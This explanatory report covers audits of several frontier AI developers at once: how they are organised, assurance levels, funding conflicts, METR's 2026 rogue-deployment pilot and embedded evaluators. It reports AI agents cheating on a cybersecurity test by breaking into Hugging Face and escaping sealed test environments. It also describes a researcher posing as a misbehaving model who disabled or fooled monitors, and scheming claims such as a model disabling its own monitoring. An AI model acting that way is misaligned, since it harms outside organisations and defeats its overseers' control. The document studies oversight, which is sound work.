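# Safety verification across several AI developers, and what happens when some stay outside

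## What is a safety verification regime that covers several developers?

A safety verification regime is a standing arrangement in which outside parties check several AI developers against stated safety requirements. The relevant developers are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that has accepted the checks is a participant, and a frontier developer that has not accepted them or has left the regime is an outsider.

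In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing a system or the organisation that runs it. They say an audit usually involves both. They also wrote that this kind of auditing did not yet exist for frontier AI at the end of 2025, when outside assessment was voluntary, done in one-off snapshots, and limited to a few developers.

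*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) listed questions that different people might want answered about an AI company's claims. One was whether a developer can check that its rivals are following good practice and not cutting corners to get ahead. Answering that requires inspecting more than one firm. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems attacked computers they should not have accessed, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary and leaves open most of how verification would work.

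### The five parts of a regime

A safety verification regime that covers several developers needs a requirement, a verifier, access, a report and a consequence. To see what each part does, suppose several developers agree on a rule for whenever they train or test AI agents, which are models that work through tasks on their own by running programs and using tools. A filter must block every connection to a computer that is not on an approved list, and a staff member must look into each blocked attempt within a day. Such a rule would address a problem that has already occurred. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations'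 systems.

A requirement has to be specific enough that a verifier can tell whether a company has met it. "Contain agents responsibly" is too vague for that, but under the connection rule a verifier can check whether someone looked into a blocked attempt by the next day. The connection rule is still weak if each company writes its own approved list, because the company can approve anything it likes and a verifier will then certify a filter that stops very little.

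The verifier is whoever does the checking. One kind is an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access close to an employee's. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and practitioners, sets three conditions for independence. The frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The condition about other business is already a problem for Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, because the two firms have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide.

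What a verifier can find depends on its access. With an ordinary customer's access, it could learn nothing about the connection rule, because customers never interact with agents in training. It needs the filter's settings, the logs and time with the staff who read them. Ideally, it would also have permission to make a test agent attempt a forbidden connection, unannounced, and time the response. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit assurance along these lines. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company provides, which in this case would be an emailed log file. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception, which in this case would mean establishing that no second cluster of machines is running agents without a filter. In January 2026, they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

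The verifier then reports its findings. It might give the full report to the company's board, and perhaps to a regulator, but publish a shortened version, since a public list of gaps in the filter would help an attacker. Findings also go out of date when the system changes, so a company that rewrites its filter in March cannot rely for long on a pass from February. In a regime that covers several developers, someone must also decide whether rivals can read the report. A report that only the company's board reads can help that company improve, but it will not reassure competitors.

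The consequence is what happens after a failure, and designs differ most on this point. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. In the mildest, pausing is voluntary and backed only by public pressure. In another, the developers agree among themselves to pause under set conditions. In a stricter version, a single auditor evaluates the models of several developers, and all of the developers pause if any one model fails. The fourth relies on law. If these versions were applied to the connection rule, the same late review of a blocked attempt could bring one company bad press or halt agent training at every participant.

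The White House commitments of July 2023 show what can happen when parts of a regime are left out. Seven companies made eight promises on testing, transparency and other matters, with no means of enforcement. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) found that the companies had improved their adversarial testing but had not achieved meaningful transparency or accountability. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who reviewed the companies' answers for the magazine, could not tell whether they would have done the same things without the commitments. The commentator Mowshowitz raises a similar worry about the newer proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He writes that the major developers already test their models and let third parties test them, but he cannot find anything that attaches consequences to the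 results.

### What there is to verify

The connection rule concerns how a company behaves. A regime might instead check a model's properties, or how fast and at what scale a company builds. How much the rivals matter depends on which of these the regime checks.

Checks on a model cover what it can do, what it tends to do, and how well its safeguards hold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, an assessor can confirm the developer's own work, for instance by re-running the tests on a model that the developer places just below a danger threshold. The assessor can also apply its own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. The Forum also counts outside experts who help with a developer's own testing, though that is closer to contracting than to checking. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is hard to make the results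 meaningful outside the test settings. These checks concern one company alone, since whether a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, for example, does not depend on what any other developer is doing.

Checks on practices examine how the company handles the model, including who can copy it, what it does inside the firm before release, and who may overrule the safety staff. Brundage and colleagues argue that tests of the model cannot replace these checks, since a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. These checks, too, are useful even when only one firm undergoes them, so Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, could commit Anthropic, the company he heads, to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. But audits take money and time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some developers undergo them, the responsible ones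 bear a burden that the others avoid.

The case for limiting the pace or scale of development depends on whether other developers do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Under the proposal, as reported by the Turkish broadcaster NTV in *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a company could not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of the next one for 60 to 90 days after training. If one developer waited 90 days and its closest rival did not, the developer that waited would lose three months of its lead, while the rival's next model would arrive on schedule. Waiting therefore makes sense as a way to slow the whole field only if the other developers wait too and each can see that the others are waiting.

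A limit that one developer adopts alone can still be useful. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks and began trying out a 14-day wait of its own, though no rival was bound to do the same. According to NTV, the delay was meant to protect the model against theft and bring its behaviour closer to human aims, both of which a company can do alone. This makes the company's own next model safer, perhaps much safer, but does not slow other developers.

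Proposals of this kind therefore rely mainly on mutual checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs. They make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* covers a looser arrangement, in which every frontier developer submits a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough, and an international body approves or rejects it. Checking that developers follow the approved plan is feasible if someone monitors the large stocks of computing power used for training. Without such monitoring, checking is considerably harder, and if it had to start soon, inspectors would probably have to read the developers' code.

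### Who counts as an outsider

A developer that refuses every check is clearly outside the regime. It may be more common for a developer to sign up and not follow through, because signing is easy and refusing draws attention. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks, but The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every component by the deadline. A list of signatories therefore doesn't reliably show which developers are inside the regime.

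More often a developer accepts part of a regime and stays outside the rest. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. OpenAI maintains that it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz grants is plausible. The same conduct can therefore fully meet one requirement and only partly meet another. Mowshowitz later wrote that companies in general were letting evaluators in without giving the full access promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

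A developer can also leave midway. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, reporters asked sixteen signatories of the earlier White House commitments after the 2024 American election whether they would keep to them, and only some said outright that they would. The others may not have left, but their silence shows how a voluntary arrangement can lose members without anyone announcing it. The verifier knows a good deal about a developer that has left, unlike one that never joined, but that knowledge is going out of date.

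Some developers are outside the regime because no rule applies to them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, apply some of their provisions only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare notes. A young company with a very capable model and few sales could fall below that threshold but still meet the definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which is based on capability and includes systems up to a year behind the best. A large, well-known developer in another jurisdiction may also have no duty that the regime's home government can enforce. Neither company has refused to take part, and either could volunteer.

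A developer that publishes its model weights fits least well into such a regime. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and pass it on. Such a developer may be quite willing to let a verifier in, and an assessor can study a published model more freely than a closed one. But if the model fails a test after publication, withdrawing it from the company's website does not remove the copies other people already have. Brundage and colleagues largely leave open-weight models aside for this sort of reason, and only part of their proposal applies to such models.

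These kinds overlap. A foreign developer can publish its weights and also refuse all checks on how it trained the model.

### Five terms from economics

A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. If the connection rule makes it less likely that a swarm of agents will take over machines across the internet, everyone with a computer benefits, including the customers and staff of a developer that ignored the rule.

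A club good is also shared, but non-members can be kept out. Suppose the verifier finds a new way agents get past filters and sends a confidential warning only to participants. They can all use the warning at once, while a developer outside the regime learns of the problem when it occurs on its own machines.

Joint production means that one activity yields several outputs. An inspection of a developer's filter, for example, can both lower the risk to the public and produce a certificate that helps the developer win a contract with a cautious bank. The member benefit is the part of an inspection's value that only participants receive, and its size strongly affects whether companies join voluntarily.

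Free riding means benefiting from something that others pay for without contributing to it. A developer outside the regime free rides when its four audited rivals keep the industry free of disasters and the public stays calm about AI, which helps the outsider sell its products even though it hasn't paid for an inspection.

Leakage is the movement of users, staff, computing power or risky work from participants to outsiders because of the regime. For example, a customer who dislikes the filter may switch to a developer whose agents can connect to anything. Leakage can make people less safe because the risky work continues with developers that no verifier checks. Free riding is unfair to the developers that comply, but it does not necessarily reduce safety.

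### An industry of five equal developers

An invented industry of five frontier developers, A to E, can illustrate these effects. The developers are alike in every relevant respect: their models are equally capable, they have the same number of users, an audit costs each of them the same, and without audits each is equally likely to cause a serious accident. One verifier offers all five the same check against the same requirement, and each decides whether to accept. Every audit has some benefits for everyone and others only for participants, and the audited company bears the cost. In the simplest case, A, B, C and D accept and E refuses outright.

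The example treats all five developers as equal so that when E ends up richer or more dangerous than the other four, the only possible cause is that E stayed outside the regime. Real developers are far from equal, and a regime that lacks the market leader is in a different position from one that lacks a straggler.

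## How are audits of several developers organised?

Once developers A to D have agreed to let outsiders check the connection rule, they have to settle who picks the verifier, who pays, who writes the test, who may read the logs and who publishes the results. The table compares four arrangements. Developers and governments have used the first three, while the fourth comes from proposals for legislation.

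| | Separate contracts | One evaluator, one protocol | State testing | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the verifier | Each developer | The participants, by accepting the evaluator's invitation | The government | Each developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | The developer, or the evaluator's donors | Donors, or the participants together | Taxpayers | The developer |
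| Who sets the standard | Developer and evaluator, contract by contract | The evaluator, after talks with the participants | The state body | The government sets the outcome, the verifier chooses the tests |
| Who sees confidential material | That developer's evaluator | One evaluator, for all participants | Government testers | The chosen verifier, and the government when it inspects that verifier |
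| Who publishes | The evaluator, after the developer's redactions | The evaluator, after each participant's redactions | The state body, within its agreement | The verifier issues a certificate, the government keeps the list |

Today, each developer usually signs a separate contract with an evaluator. Developer A approaches an evaluator, and the two agree on a question, what the evaluator may look at and how long the work will take. The evaluator drafts a report, and A asks for deletions before publication. Meanwhile, B hires someone else to answer a different question. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees the terms of such contracts, and that developers have a large say over the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. If E declines to hire anyone, the other four contracts continue, because nothing links them. But without a link, the results can be hard to compare.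 If A's evaluator timed the response to a blocked connection and B's evaluator only read the written policy, nobody can tell from the two reports which company contains its agents better.

Alternatively, one evaluator can write a single protocol and take it to every developer. It might propose attempting twenty forbidden connections at random hours over a month, negotiate access with each company, make the same attempts everywhere and report the results together. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran an exercise of this general kind in 2026. If staff at A look into nineteen of the twenty attempts within a day and staff at B look into eleven, readers can compare the two companies' responses. But every company has to accept the protocol, so the most reluctant one has a lot of influence over how deep the audit goes. If C threatens to leave unless the evaluator announces the attempts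 in advance, the evaluator must choose between a weak test of four companies and a better test of three.

When E declines this kind of audit, the comparison is incomplete and anonymity is harder to keep. An evaluator may promise to report a failure without naming the company. That hides the company fairly well among five participants, but if there are only two, the one that did not fail knows who did.

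In the third arrangement, a government body tests models under an agreement with each developer. The developer hands over a model, often before release. The government's testers choose and run the tests, then report to the developer and sometimes to the public. Because taxpayers fund the work, the testers don't rely on the developer's business, but they still need its cooperation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes independent tests as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses, and considers the science too young for them to certify a system as safe. If E refuses an agreement, the testers can still buy access to its products like any customer, but they lose access to its unreleased models. A developer abroad may refuse a state tester even if it would accept a private one, because it would be revealing its secrets to a foreign government.

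The fourth arrangement divides the work between government and private firms. Fathom, an American nonprofit that promotes the model, calls these firms Independent Verification Organizations. The government first sets an outcome, for instance that no agent in training reaches an outside computer without the owner's permission. Private verifiers then apply for a licence and explain how they would check for that outcome. A developer picks and pays a licensed verifier, which inspects it and issues or refuses a certificate. The government inspects the verifiers and withdraws licences from the lax ones. The main attraction is speed, because when agents find a new way round filters, a verifier can change its tests the same week without waiting for a legislature.

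This model depends heavily on the science of evaluation. A government can compare boiler inspectors by how often their clients' boilers explode. It has no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so it has to judge AI verifiers largely by their methods, which are immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. If licensing is voluntary and E declines, the scheme still works for the other four, but E goes without a certificate and whatever legal advantages come with it.

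### How much confidence an audit gives

Two audits of the same rule can deserve very different amounts of trust, whoever organised them. Brundage and colleagues label this difference with four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. A level describes how sure the auditor can be of the conclusion, not how well the developer did, so a developer can pass or fail an audit at any level.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. To check the connection rule, it might read the logs A supplies and test the filter on one cluster of machines. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's claims and examines the company as a whole. It could interview the staff who review blocked attempts, find out who may add an address to the approved list, and use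 records of computing power to check which clusters are running agents.

At AAL-3 the auditor would take even less for granted, and might collect the logs from the machines itself. At AAL-4 it could rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Neither level is achievable yet, so Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI in general, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

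Audit levels matter more when several firms are audited, because deeper audits tend to find more faults. Suppose A and B each have ten faults in how they contain their agents. An AAL-1 audit of A finds two, and an AAL-2 audit of B finds six. A bank choosing between them would conclude that B is more careless, although the companies are equally bad and B had the better inspection. B would have looked better with the shallower audit, and may choose it next year. Labelling each report with its audit level would at least warn the bank not to compare the totals, but a fair comparison needs audits at the same level.

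Comparing developers also requires audits of about the same date, because findings go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A common way of reporting would help too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's industry department, offers reporting principles for every kind of evaluator, partly so that readers can compare results.

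### Checking a company against its own rules

Outside checks can begin before the developers agree on a common requirement, because many of them have written their own rules. By May 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, which is a company's policy for keeping catastrophic risks from its AI at an acceptable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its framework. The paper distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had by then committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

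Frameworks are often too general to check line by line, so the reviewer may first translate the text into controls, each of which is either in place or missing. A promise to "monitor agents closely" could become a control requiring a named employee to examine every alert within 24 hours. The reviewer can also grade how mature each process is, or work from the framework as written, which is cheaper but leaves more to judgement. It then gathers evidence, ranging from organisation charts and internal reports to staff interviews, monitoring systems and code.

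Homewood and colleagues sketch reviews of very different strength. In the minimal version, a large accounting firm reads documents about how the company plans to govern itself. The company announces that a review took place, but doesn't delay any development or release until the result is known. In the comprehensive version, domain experts join the accountants, and they examine technical evidence every year. The company publishes a summary, gives important stakeholders the details privately, and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Rivals would learn almost nothing from the minimal version, since the company could make the same announcement after a terrible result.

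Rivals have a reason to want the stronger version. Homewood and colleagues point out that some companies, including Meta and OpenAI, define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have deployed. If developer B plans to relax a safeguard because it wrongly believes developer A has done so, a credible review of A could correct that belief before B acts.

Compliance reviews are a poor way to compare developers because they check each developer against its own framework. Developer A's framework might require it to stop training after a failed containment test, while developer B's might require it only to "consider appropriate measures". B can then pass every year with weaker practices than A. Reviews may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because vague commitments are harder to break. Reviews are much better at detecting when a company has broken its commitments, and they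 can do this at one company whether or not another has agreed to a review or has a framework.

### Conditions for working inside a developer

Much of the argument for embedded evaluators concerns timing. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on things a model test does not cover, such as whether the company monitors every copy in use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

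Working inside a company can make evaluators better informed but also more dependent on the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 lists five minimum conditions meant to prevent this dependence. The first is independence, which covers ownership, other business and payment, and requires the evaluator to keep full editorial control. The second is that each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

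The third condition is transparency about methods, findings and access. Evaluators should be able to speak freely to the board and publish their evidence. The company may request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The fourth condition is protection for the evaluator from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. The fifth is that the evaluator has the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

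The exception for intellectual property could be very broad, since a frontier developer can plausibly call most details of its training a trade secret. The protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, even evaluators with staff badges will learn much less if employees avoid them.

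The letter covers the terms on which evaluators work and says little about what they should look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published twelve days later, proposes that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by the developer. The principles deal with scheming, which means an AI model covertly working against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), there are four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

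- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would notice.

These claims need different evidence. Findings on the second depend on how hard the evaluators tried, so a weak team may confirm a claim that a strong team would refute. A single transcript of a model disabling its own monitoring could disprove the third, but proving it would require a search through everything the model did inside the company. The fourth affects how much anyone can conclude about the third, since a search finds only subversion that leaves a trace.

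Basing an audit on claims lets auditors check A, B, C and D against the same four claims, even if their systems differ too much for identical tests to make sense. The approach has some industry support. The Frontier Model Forum describes confirming safety claims as one purpose of outside assessment, and OpenAI has written that the most useful evaluation reports specify the claim the test was meant to examine. But someone has to set the same wording for every developer, because "the model never attempted subversion" and "we observed no attempts at subversion" look similar on a certificate, and a company with no monitoring could truthfully sign the second.

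### Who pays, and who chooses

An evaluator usually depends on the developer for money, access or both. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of the American energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. They also describe less blatant conflicts of interest, such as an assessor relying on one company for most of its contracts, or its staff holding shares in a former employer or hoping to work there later. They write that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias auditors' findings in management's favour even when nobody commits fraud.

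Refusing payment removes only part of a developer's influence over its auditor. Tom's Guide reported that METR assessed one of Anthropic's models without pay in 2026 and that Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. A nonprofit funded by donations also cannot do its work if the company stops giving it access.

Evaluator shopping is the practice of choosing the verifier most likely to give a favourable result. Suppose A talks to three evaluators. Two want to stage unannounced connections and the third is content with an emailed log file, so A hires the third. This need not involve dishonesty, since the third evaluator may sincerely think the log file is enough. If B, C and D do the same, strict evaluators lose business and have a reason to lower their standards. The danger is greatest with separate contracts and with licensed verifiers, because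 the developer chooses the verifier in both. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement, compulsory disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors. They also propose a body, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

A more thorough remedy is to stop developers from paying and choosing their own evaluators. In a pooled scheme, all participants pay into one fund, which pays the evaluators. Under assignment, someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie point to the German inspection associations known as TÜV. These began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector employed by such an association has less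 to fear from an angry boiler owner than an inspector hired by that owner.

Experimental evidence also comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the result does not show how much central payment or random assignment would achieve alone. It is also much easier to remeasure a chimney's emissions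 than to recheck a claim that a model has no tendency to deceive.

The objections to applying this to AI are serious. Unlike measuring smoke, judging whether a training run rewarded subversion takes skills that few auditors have, so a random draw might send a developer a team without them. The developer would also have to open its most valuable secrets to people it did not choose. Homewood and colleagues give that worry some basis, citing a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. If the contributors run the fund, evaluators no longer depend on one company but may still avoid findings that embarrass the whole industry.

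When developers fund audits through a voluntary pool, any of them can stop contributing. If five developers pay $10 million each, the fund has $50 million. If one leaves, the other four must either accept a fund of $40 million or pay $12.5 million each to keep it at $50 million. In a real industry, one or two companies might provide most of the money, and either could influence the fund by threatening to leave, even if no one altered an audit report.

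More money would not immediately produce more evaluators. In October 2026, CNBC described the field as a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI examining questions about subversion. At that rate, one team would need twenty months to audit five developers, and the first company's results would be more than a year old when the last company's arrived. Five teams could work at the same time, but that would take thirty people for one type of risk, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants several organisations inside each company.

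Auditing is also getting more expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to run through a single cybersecurity benchmark, not counting engineers' time. Agents also produce far more records than people can read. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used other AI agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method had its own limitations and biases.

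Rules that protect independence make the shortage worse, at least for a while. Apollo Research keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluations of that company. Waiting periods would exclude people who have recently left a developer. Both rules are sensible, but they rule out some of the few people who have worked on a frontier training run.

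## Which developers took part in the exercises of 2026, and on what terms?

In early 2026, METR ran what it called a pilot exercise to assess four frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents that these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies joined voluntarily, so the terms show what four rivals were willing to accept.

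### What the four companies handed over

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while reasoning through a task. Each also shared non-public information about its models' capabilities, how it used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), companies also reported some incidents to METR privately and said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible.

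METR could check some of this with its own tests, which included eight open-ended challenges, one of them to hack METR's own infrastructure. It had to take other things more on trust. For example, an evaluator who saw only the finished model would struggle to find out whether its developer had trained it to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would make monitors that read the reasoning less reliable.

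METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could have made one highly robust, for instance by keeping a large deployment hidden while the company was actively investigating. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months. The conclusion covers the four companies as a group and does not identify which was most at risk.

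METR assessed companies rather than particular models, and did not tie the exercise to any product release. Evaluators who test a model just before its release often have very little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model and got four. According to a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A periodic assessment of the whole company avoids the release deadline and can cover models that the company uses internally and may never sell.

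### Who controlled the public report

METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, but the agreements gave them no right to approve it. METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. Under earlier arrangements, some companies had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

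The companies could therefore stop METR from publishing many of the facts, but they could not dictate its conclusions. Suppose METR had learned that developer A's monitoring system was switched off for three weeks. A could have insisted that METR leave out A's name, or the whole episode, but it could not have made METR write that monitoring at the four companies was adequate.

METR didn't mark every redaction. It noted one only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. It also wrote that companies had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and the text doesn't mark these removals. The omissions matter little to readers who trust METR's judgement, but they make it harder for outsiders to check its conclusions.

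METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for the companies to join, since none had to fear coming last in a ranking. But it also meant that the most careful of the four got no public credit for it. A customer or regulator would learn a good deal about the industry but very little about which of the four to choose.

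METR said it accepted such terms because its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main assessment. METR also disclosed, NPR reported, that it worked from a research centre that hosted some AI company staff, and that some people on an evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and "can almost dictate terms".

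### Leaving without anyone knowing

A company could leave METR's pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. Because the private reports came before that approval, a company could have read METR's findings about itself, disliked them and left without the public knowing it had taken part. There is no sign that any company did so, but a silent exit would not be expected to leave one.

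Suppose, for example, that an evaluator invites 100 developers, and 20 of them have serious problems containing their agents. Ten of those 20 leave after reading their private reports. Five of the other 80 leave for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of staff. If the evaluator named the 15 that left, readers would know that two-thirds of them had serious problems, and leaving would look very bad.

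Now suppose that companies can leave silently, and that the evaluator never invited another 85 developers, of which one in five, or 17, also have serious problems. Of the 100 absent developers, 27 then have serious problems, a rate of 27% against 20% in the industry as a whole. Readers cannot tell the 15 that left from the 85 never invited, so they can infer little about any one company from its absence.

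Of the 85 developers that remain, ten have serious problems, or about 12%. The published findings then make the industry look safer than it is, even if the evaluator has described every remaining company honestly. METR's report covers only four companies, which is too few to estimate the size of this effect, and it may be zero.

The absence of SpaceXAI or DeepSeek from METR's report is weak evidence about either company, because METR might not have invited them, they might have declined, or they might have started and left. Readers also can't assume that METR's conclusion applies to them. A developer with weaker models might have agents less able to start a rogue deployment, but its monitoring might also be worse. The four developers that stayed could easily have left, so their staying is mild evidence that their private reports contained nothing they found intolerable.

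Still, there is a reasonable case for letting developers leave without an announcement. A company's lawyers would worry about joining an exercise with no established template, and would worry more if leaving meant public embarrassment. If METR had insisted on announcing departures, it might have had two participants rather than four. METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

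METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. A second report would make it harder for a company to drop out unnoticed, because readers could compare the two lists of participants. If a company appeared only in the first, people would ask why, and it would have to give some reason, even if only that its staff were busy.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

METR's pilot also drew on a separate collaboration, started by a member of Anthropic's staff, in which a METR researcher spent weeks at the company testing the software that monitors its agents. The researcher had access to internal systems and, acting as a misbehaving AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR noted that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. AI models do much of their planning in a chain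 of thought that monitors can read, so METR judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

This is a fairly good example of what inside access can add. The METR researcher learned how to get past the monitoring system and why a model would have more trouble doing the same, while a reviewer reading a description of the system would probably have learned only what it was supposed to catch.

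In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI arm, as its first standing embedded evaluator. NPR reported that the evaluators would have employee-like access, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest from Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of 13 October based on two people who knew about the negotiations. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI had said much the same days later. But the sources said both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October to protect their trade secrets. One source added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

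Both companies partly disputed this. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it normally removes only confidential details, and that reviewers can tell readers when the cuts were large. Faculty has the deepest access of any evaluator at Anthropic, but if Anthropic counts it as a new firm, it may also be among the least free to publish.

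The companies and evaluators also discussed having company staff watch the embedded teams, and banning reviewers from working at two AI companies at once. The ban would seriously hinder a regime that covers several developers. METR could write about four companies together because it had seen confidential material from all of them. If the ban applied only to individuals, METR could still send different people to each company and combine what they found, provided they were allowed to talk to each other. If it applied to whole organisations, no embedded evaluator could compare two developers directly.

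### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. Their tasks are quite different.

Apollo Research has the assignment closest to a general audit of a model's loyalty. Its team of six is to spend four months at OpenAI testing the four claims about subversion set out earlier. It is to publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to training data, monitoring systems, checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training), and selected released and unreleased models.

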